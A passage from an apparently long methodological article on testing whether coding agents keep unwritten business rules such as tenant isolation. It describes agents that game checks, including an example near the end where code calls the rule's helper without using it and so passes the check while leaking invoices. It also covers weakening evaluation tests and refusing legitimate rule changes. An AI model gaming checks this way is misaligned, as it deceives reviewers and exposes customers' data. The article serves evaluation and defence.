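A contradiction in the code doesn't show which side is wrong. A chat application checked the rule for removing a member in two places, once to decide whether to show the button and once to carry out the removal. The two checks disagreed about members of equal rank, and both agents noticed. The requirements allow the removal, so the button check was wrong. The code-first agent proposed changing the removal check to match the button check, which would have broken the correct code.

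#### Who judged the bugs

Nobody had a list of the real bugs in these applications, so a separate session of Opus 5 compiled one from the failing tests. It decided which tests were valid and merged duplicates, without being told which agent had written them. Two of the researchers checked 25 of the bugs and judged all of them genuine, though four might not matter in practice. But Opus 5 also wrote the tests and built ten of the applications, so if it misread the requirements the same way in all three roles, the mistake could go unnoticed.

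#### Why the requirements can't take all the credit

Requirements-first found 126 bugs and code-first found 113, a difference too small to establish that one method finds more. When Shukla and colleagues ran each method three times and judged all the results together, code-first averaged 126 and requirements-first 123.

This main comparison also changed several things at once. The requirements-first agent could read both the requirements and the code, while the other could read only the code, and their prompts asked for different kinds of search. Shukla and colleagues had earlier compared two agents with closely matched prompts. One wrote its invariants from the requirements alone, the other from the code alone, and neither could change them afterwards. The results led the researchers to design the requirements-first agent.

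| | Requirements | Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Main comparison:** tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Candidate bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Bugs per test | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| **Matched comparison:** tests written | 704 | 502 |
| Candidate bugs found | 78 | 117 |
| Bugs per test | 0.11 | 0.23 |

With matched prompts, invariants from the code helped find more bugs, and twice as many per test. The advantage in the main comparison therefore probably came from the prompt, the freedom to revise the invariants, or the combination of both sources.

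The difference in the kinds of bugs is more consistent. Across the three runs of each method in the main comparison, mishandled input made up 26% to 27% of the requirements-first agent's bugs and 42% to 48% of the code-first agent's. Errors involving states, data integrity or overlapping operations made up 29% to 31% of the requirements-first agent's bugs and 15% to 19% of the code-first agent's.

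The independence argument is therefore right about wrong rules that the code applies consistently, because an author with no other source has little reason to question them. But the argument's conclusion is too strong, because an author who reads the code can find places where the code contradicts itself, and these applications had many.

### Rules that no document contains

These experiments mostly concern rules that someone had written down. In Shukla and colleagues' study, the agents that built the applications were given the requirements as their task. PBT-Bench uses documented rules, and Haeri and Ghelichi wrote theirs by hand. In the invoicing service, by contrast, tenant isolation appears only in the existing code.

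Hiding the code from the test author removes the bias, but it also removes the only evidence for an unwritten rule. An author that saw only the request for a CSV export might guess from general knowledge that companies shouldn't see each other's invoices, but it couldn't learn that paid invoices are final in this service.

A partial solution, as with specification mining, is to take the rules from the repository as it was before the patch. The test author writes the rules down before opening the patch to learn how to call the new export. The requirements-first agent worked in a similar order, but none of these experiments used existing code in place of the requirements.

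The published scores may therefore be too optimistic for this task. The agent would have to notice a pattern that no one has written down and decide whether it is a rule. For `LookupDict`, a maintainer's old reply settled the question, but a codebase with no documents may have nothing similar. PBT-Bench also leaves out bugs that depend on database state, which would exclude the two-company test of the invoice export. In Shukla and colleagues' main comparison, starting from the requirements gave almost no advantage on access control, the category closest to tenant isolation.

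Neither order of reading helps an agent find an unrecorded rule, such as the finance director's promise about void invoices, but the agent could easily write the test once somebody told it the rule. People may not have to add much. Across Haeri and Ghelichi's eight main tasks, which had 38 rules in all, people needed to add or correct only five rules in Sonnet 4.6's drafts. All five concerned errors or boundary cases, and they belonged to the four tasks on which tests based on the model's own rules had missed faults.

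## Building an evaluation for a real codebase

None of the benchmarks described so far tests tenant isolation as a rule that shows only in the existing code. A company that wants to know whether an agent will leak its customers' invoices therefore has to test agents on its own codebase. The invoicing service is small enough to show the whole procedure.

### Confirming the rules with their owners

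The evaluator first collects candidate rules from mining tools, past bug reports and the people who run the business. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) suggests also looking in optional parameters, settings loaded at startup and query conditions. In that paper, an agent rewriting an old system carried over the rules that the code enforced with explicit checks but missed several hidden in these other places, such as a query condition that kept only records with an id above zero.

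The owners then confirm, narrow or reject each candidate. They will find it easier to judge concrete cases ("may a support worker open this invoice?") than general statements.

| Candidate rule | Evidence | Owners' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Every handler returns only the caller's company's invoices | 46 of 48 handlers use `visible_invoices` | Narrowed to customers, because support staff may open any invoice |
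| A paid invoice never changes status | Three exceptions in the log | Confirmed, because a faulty script caused the exceptions |
| Lists show the newest invoice first | Every list does this | Rejected, because nobody relies on it |
| Exports never include void invoices | None in the repository | Confirmed by the finance director |

The evaluator can record each rule's scope, condition and exceptions, as He and colleagues do. They store the evidence separately from the scope because a test can be evidence for a rule about production code.

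The evaluator also notes whether an agent could work out each rule without being told. An agent could not work out the rule about void invoices, so following it can count towards skill only if the agent receives the rule in writing.

### Writing tasks with a tempting shortcut

Each task is an ordinary request that doesn't mention the rule. The easiest way to fulfil the request breaks the rule, but another solution follows the rule and still gives the user everything they asked for.

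| Request | Tempting shortcut | Rule at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Let customers download selected invoices as a CSV file | Fetch the invoices by id | Tenant isolation (reads) |
| Import invoices from a spreadsheet and update any that already exist | Match them by invoice number alone | Tenant isolation (writes) |
| Let users restore an earlier version of an invoice's description | Restore the whole saved row, including its status | A paid invoice is final |
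| Let clerks edit an invoice's memo from the mobile app | Copy every submitted field into the row | Only accountants may change totals |

Someone who doesn't know which rule the task tests should write or edit the request, because someone who knows the rule may hint at it. A programmer can then write the simplest patch that works. If that patch happens to preserve the rule, the task is unlikely to reveal much.

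### Checking the tests before using them

The evaluator runs the functional and invariant tests on a good patch and a known-bad patch, as *SWE-Gate* does. One of each isn't enough, because a test may reject good solutions that differ from the reference and accept bad ones that nobody thought of. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked every task in *SWE-Clar*, a benchmark of 100 freelance software jobs, with a second correct program that behaves the same as the reference and a program that deliberately breaks a single requirement.

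For the CSV export, the evaluator can go further and seed several different faults:

| Version of the export | Functional test | Invariant test |
|---|---|---|
| Uses `visible_invoices` | passes | passes |
| Rejects any request that includes another company's invoice | passes | passes |
| Fetches invoices by id | passes | fails |
| Filters by a company named in the request | passes | fails |
| Checks only the first id in the list | passes | fails |
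| Returns the right rows, but adds a total that includes other companies' invoices | passes | fails |

If a test gives any other result, the evaluator corrects the test before running an agent. The invariant tests for existing pages must also pass on the code before the agent changes it.

### Putting the rule in three places

The agent attempts each task under three conditions, in separate sessions. The repository, the request and the hidden tests stay the same, and only the location of one sentence changes:

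- **Prompt.** The request includes "Customers may export only their own company's invoices."
- **Document.** The same sentence is in a contributor guide and not in the request.
- **Code only.** The sentence appears nowhere, but the existing pages follow the rule.

The document that contains a rule affects what the evaluation tests. Many harnesses load an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md` into every session, so a rule placed there tests whether the agent applies it. A rule in an ordinary guide also tests whether the agent looks for it. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), which studies what agents do when existing code conflicts with a new instruction, compares placing the same written rule in the task and in the instruction file.

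The pattern of results on one task suggests what went wrong:

| Prompt | Document | Code only | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| breaks rule | breaks rule | breaks rule | The agent can't apply the rule reliably |
| keeps rule | breaks rule | breaks rule | It didn't find the document, or didn't act on it |
| keeps rule | keeps rule | breaks rule | It didn't infer the rule from the code |
| keeps rule | keeps rule | keeps rule | It inferred the rule, already knew it or was lucky |

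Models can answer correctly about a rule and still fail to apply it, and this happens often enough that an evaluation needs a separate condition for it. Li and colleagues asked models about each requirement in one session and had them write the software in another. Both sessions started from the same conversation with the client. In 6% to 8% of all cases, depending on the model, the answer about the requirement was correct but the software failed the test for it.

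The last row of the table needs a control, because a model may guess the rule without reading the code. In *Build-and-Find* (Lin, 2026), agents answered multiple-choice questions about the design of a codebase. They answered 97.2% correctly without seeing the code and 96.7% with it, so their high accuracy was no evidence that they had learned anything from the code.

One control is a second version of the repository that follows the opposite rule. If no page in the original service lets anyone reopen a paid invoice, several pages in the altered version let accountants do so, and the task requires the new feature to work the same way. An agent that infers rules from the code should behave differently in the two versions, while one that relies on general habits will probably fail in one of them.

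### Tasks where changing the rule is correct

An agent that refuses to touch anything unusual would do well on any of the tasks so far that it completed. The evaluation therefore also needs requests that explicitly change a rule, such as "Let senior accountants reopen a paid invoice if they give a written reason."

For this task, the evaluator replaces the test that forbids reopening a paid invoice. The new tests check that a senior accountant can reopen one by giving a reason, that nobody else can, and that companies still can't see each other's invoices. Two known-bad patches are useful here, one that leaves paid invoices final and one that lets any user reopen them.

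*Precedent or Intent?* tests whether agents follow an instruction that contradicts every existing example in the code. In its running example, all six existing parts of an application send task ids as whole numbers. The request requires the new part to send them as text and gives this instruction priority over the existing code. Nothing in the repository suggests using text, so an agent that does so must be following the instruction.

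The evaluator has to decide in advance whether the task or the written rules take priority when they conflict. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tests four coding agents with and without a file of rules, and its hidden tests follow the task wherever it conflicts with the file. This is a sensible default if the user has authority over the rule. A contractor who asks for an export of every company's invoices may not have that authority, so the prompt should make clear who is asking.

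A third group of tasks can't be completed properly without more information. One example is the earlier request to let accountants download invoices for all the companies they work for. A person or a program plays the owner and answers from a private list of decisions.

### Five scores

Suppose an agent produces *W* working patches for *N* tasks that require it to preserve a rule, and *V* of those patches break the rule. The functional and joint success rates that *SWE-Gate* uses are then *W* / *N* and (*W* − *V*) / *N*. The share of violations among working patches, *V* / *W*, is one minus its compliance rate. Two further scores cover refusals and questions:

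- **Unnecessary refusals** = the share of tasks needing no further information, including those that change a rule, that the agent leaves undone because of a rule
- **Useful questions** = a combination of how many questions were relevant and how many missing decisions they uncovered

The last score comes from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). It uses the same *F*<sub>1</sub> formula as Sapunov's scores for constraints. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a missing decision, and recall is the share of missing decisions that the agent asks about. Without the precision term, an agent could score well by asking about everything. With it, an agent that asks 50 questions to uncover four of five missing decisions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%.

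#### Comparing agents by their working patches

The violation rate measures how often a patch that looks finished breaks a rule. It can be a misleading way to compare two agents, because each is judged on a different set of tasks. Suppose an evaluation has 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones, and the rules are harder to preserve on the hard ones. Agent A completes only the easy tasks, while agent B completes all 100.

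| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Working patches | 40 | 100 |
| Patches that break a rule | 4 | 26 |
| Violations among working patches | 10% | 26% |
| Violations on the 40 tasks both completed | 4 | 2 |
| Joint success | 36% | 74% |

Agent B has the higher violation rate even though it broke fewer rules on the tasks that both agents completed. *SWE-Gate* reports a similar pattern. On the 152 tasks involving error behaviour, with the rule in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini followed the rule in 78.6% of its working patches and GPT-5.5 in 72.8%. But the published rates imply that GPT-4o-mini had only 14 working patches, compared with 114 for GPT-5.5. Joint success (a working patch that follows the rule) was 7.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 54.6% for GPT-5.5.

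Joint success has a weakness too, because it counts a patch that does nothing and a patch that leaks data as equal failures. A company that merges patches without review should also look at *V* / *N*, the number of harmful patches per task attempted. Agent B is worse by that measure, at 26% compared with 4%. The evaluator should report all of these figures, along with the violations on tasks that both agents completed.

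### How many tasks are enough

Suppose an agent produces working patches for 60 independent tasks and none of them breaks a rule. Its true violation rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no violations in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For *n* = 60 this gives 4.9%. The quick approximation 3/*n* gives 5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 tasks without a violation.

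Running six tasks ten times each also produces 60 patches but may provide much less information. If all ten runs of a task always agree, the evaluator has only six independent results, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/6</sup>, or about 39%. The all-or-nothing results in DevIntent were close to this extreme.

Real results usually fall in between. The 60 patches are equivalent to roughly 60 / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 11, and the upper bound is about 24%. With a fixed budget, writing more tasks is therefore usually better than repeating the same ones, although a few repeats are needed to estimate the correlation.

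Different tasks can also be less independent than they look. If 40 of the 60 tasks can be solved by calling `visible_invoices`, an agent that notices this function will probably pass all 40. The tasks should cover several rules and several ways of reaching the data. Even then, the bound applies only to tasks like those in the evaluation.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) opens with this advice and warns that a single run is only one sample of an agent's behavior. Suppose both agents produce working patches for all 60 tasks. The first breaks a rule on 16 and the second on eight, with six tasks in common. If the evaluator treats the results as separate samples, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time between agents equally likely to break rules. But the agents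 differ on only 12 tasks, and the first agent broke the rule on ten of them. If either agent were equally likely to be the one that failed on each of those tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The paired comparison is more sensitive because it removes the differences in difficulty between tasks.

### Whether agents ask useful questions

Trinh and colleagues took tasks from SWE-bench Pro and a database benchmark and removed, contradicted or made vague three to five necessary details in each. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied a detail only when asked about it. Four models completed 67% to 85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the details, but 1% to 9% when they had to decide whether to ask.

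| Model | Completed with full information | Completed when it had to ask | Missing details it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The completion rates overstate how badly agents would do on everyday work, because Trinh and colleagues selected tasks that were almost impossible without asking questions, and missing a single detail meant failure. Recall, the share of missing details a model asked about, is more informative. None of the four models scored much above a third. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

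Agents benefit more from asking questions when they are told to. Li and colleagues instructed agents to clarify the requirements with a simulated client before writing any software.

| Model | No questions | After asking questions | Full requirements provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed more than half of the gap for both models. But these jobs were for new software, and the requests were obviously incomplete. An agent adding a feature to the invoicing service gets a request that looks complete, so it has less reason to ask.

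An evaluation should also let the agent ask questions at any point, since it may discover a conflict only after reading the code. When Trinh and colleagues reran the database tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 but didn't let it inspect the database, the share of missing details it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

### Several changes in a row

A single task doesn't show what happens when an agent builds on its own mistakes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request opened a new session on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests ran after every request, and the agent didn't see the results.

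On average, the final code passed every test in 51% of chains, with Claude Opus 5.5 highest at 66.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 lowest at 39.2%. The models completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time. They did worse on chains partly because a chain gives them more chances to fail, and 20 independent requests with a 95% success rate would all succeed only 36% of the time. More importantly, mistakes affected later work. A request failed about twice as often if it built on code with an unnoticed mistake. Harder stretches of a project explain some of this, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the developers' own code.

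It is less clear how often agents break something that used to work. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, this happened at some point in 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model. *SWE-CI* (2026) found that most models avoided it in fewer than a quarter of long maintenance runs. But *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found such damage in only 3.3% of features whose new behaviour worked. Its tasks were shorter, averaging 3.6 stages, and each extended one feature. The main problem there was that agents carried earlier errors forward. Success fell from 62.7% at the first stage to 28.5% for the whole feature, and after a failed stage, agents didn't notice the error in 94.9% of the following stages.

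*ChainSWE* (2026), which has agents fix several bugs in turn, attributes 48% of failures on later bugs to the state in which earlier fixes left the code. Where a single file was responsible, an earlier fix had more often left out a needed change than made an unnecessary one.

These studies test behaviour that a specification describes, so they don't measure whether agents preserve unwritten rules. Unwritten rules may be more vulnerable, because the evidence for them is the same code that agents change. Once a leaky export is in the repository, the next agent can copy it as an example of how to read invoices.

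For the invoicing service, the evaluator can give the agent the four requests from the task table one after another, without correcting its work, and run every invariant test after each request. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) also runs the original tests, unchanged, at every turn. The evaluator records which request first broke each rule and whether a later request repaired it.

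A second version of the chain can include a message to the agent when a check fails. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, a single message that verification had failed, followed by one attempt at repair, raised the average completion rate from 51% to 59%. It also made the agents 3 to 9 percentage points more likely to break a passing test somewhere in the chain. Asking another agent to review the code was no substitute, because the models correctly judged whether an implementation was right only 53% of the time.

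### Turning a rejected patch into a recorded rule

The method of Castle and Rubeck, which saves an expert's rejection of a patch as a failing test, also records the rule behind it. The rule goes into a "sketch", a document in the repository that lists the known rules, their order of priority and the questions still open. On the invoicing service, it would work like this:

1. The finance director finds a void invoice in an export, rejects the patch, supplies the correct file and explains the promise to the auditor.
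2. The team checks the sketch. If it already contains the rule, the code is wrong and the agent repairs it. If it doesn't, somebody with authority over the policy decides whether to approve a new rule.
3. The agent adds the rule to the sketch and changes the code. The rule should be general ("exports never include void invoices", not "leave out invoice 1041") but go no further than the correction justifies. The director didn't ask for void invoices to disappear from the invoice list.
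4. The team archives the case with the rejected file, the correct file and the reason. If no existing test covers the rule, the case becomes a regression test.
5. The agent's work is finished when it passes the regression tests and a reviewer, who may be a person or a model, confirms that the output follows the sketch.

The agent may propose wording but can't approve a policy change. Otherwise it could justify a bad patch by rewriting the rule the patch breaks.

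The small GPT-5.4-mini trial described earlier tested this method on an application that recommends cat breeds. Castle and Rubeck turned eight corrections into rules and compared rebuilding the program from raw examples with two other ways of producing it. All three versions passed the eight corrected cases.

| How the agent produced the program | Unseen cases passed |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt it from the original sketch and the eight raw examples | 14 of 21 |
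| Kept and repaired its code after each correction | 16 of 21 |
| Rebuilt it from the final sketch alone | 17 of 21 |

The differences are two and three cases in a single run, so they are weak evidence that written rules work better than examples. An earlier run without the separate review produced the same order (15, 18 and 19). In another run, the model received a complete specification at the start and passed all 21 cases. Owners who can already state their rules should therefore write them down first and use this method for any rules they discover later.

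### After the agents can read the rules

Once a team has confirmed its rules, it can put them in an instruction file, but agents don't always obey these files. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) converts the file into executable checks. A model splits the file into separate rules and writes a small program for most of them. Some programs search the structure of the code, some examine which modules depend on which, and others intercept forbidden commands before they run. The agent sees each violation and has up to five rounds to correct its work.

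Sharma tested this with GPT-5.2 on 300 SWE-bench tasks, using instruction files that a model had compiled from each project's documents and settings. With the checks, 88.3% of final patches had no violations, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the file. With feedback from a second model, the figure was 50.3%, lower than with the file alone. The checks didn't reduce the share of issues the agent resolved, which was 57.3% with them and 53.0% without.

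The compliance figures come from the same checks that gave the agent its feedback, so they may overstate the benefit. When a separate model reviewed the final patches against the instruction files, it found no fault with 30.1% of those written with the checks and 29.2% of those written without. Sharma suggests that this reviewer was objecting to other things. Even so, the experiment doesn't show that the agent followed the rules better in ways that the checks don't measure. The checks were also sometimes wrong. Human reviewers confirmed 82.8% of 384 violations that the checks had reported in the existing code. Most of the rules concerned style, commands and code structure, not matters such as who may see an invoice.

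An agent can satisfy a check without obeying the rule behind it. Suppose the check requires every export to call `visible_invoices`. This code passes it and still leaks data:

```python
allowed = visible_invoices(db, user)      # never used
rows = db.query(Invoice).filter(Invoice.id.in_(invoice_ids)).all()
```

The team should therefore keep two sets of tests for each rule. The agent can run one set while it works. The evaluator keeps the other hidden, uses different data and different routes to the invoices in it, and replaces it from time to time. If an agent passes 98% of the visible tests but only 80% of the hidden ones, it is probably fitting its code to the tests it can see.

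The agent's patch must also not be able to weaken the checks used to evaluate it. *SWE-Gate* discards an agent's changes to the benchmark's test files. Cuadron and Gupta run their tests in a separate container that receives only the agent's committed code. A working team can't discard every change to a test, because agents are supposed to write tests for new features. But it can keep the invariant tests in a protected folder, run the versions from before the patch, and require the rule's owner to approve any edit.

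This arrangement also handles legitimate changes to the rules. For example, to let senior accountants reopen paid invoices, the owner first updates the rule and its test in a separate change. The updated test fails on the existing code, and the agent must then make it pass without breaking the other tests.
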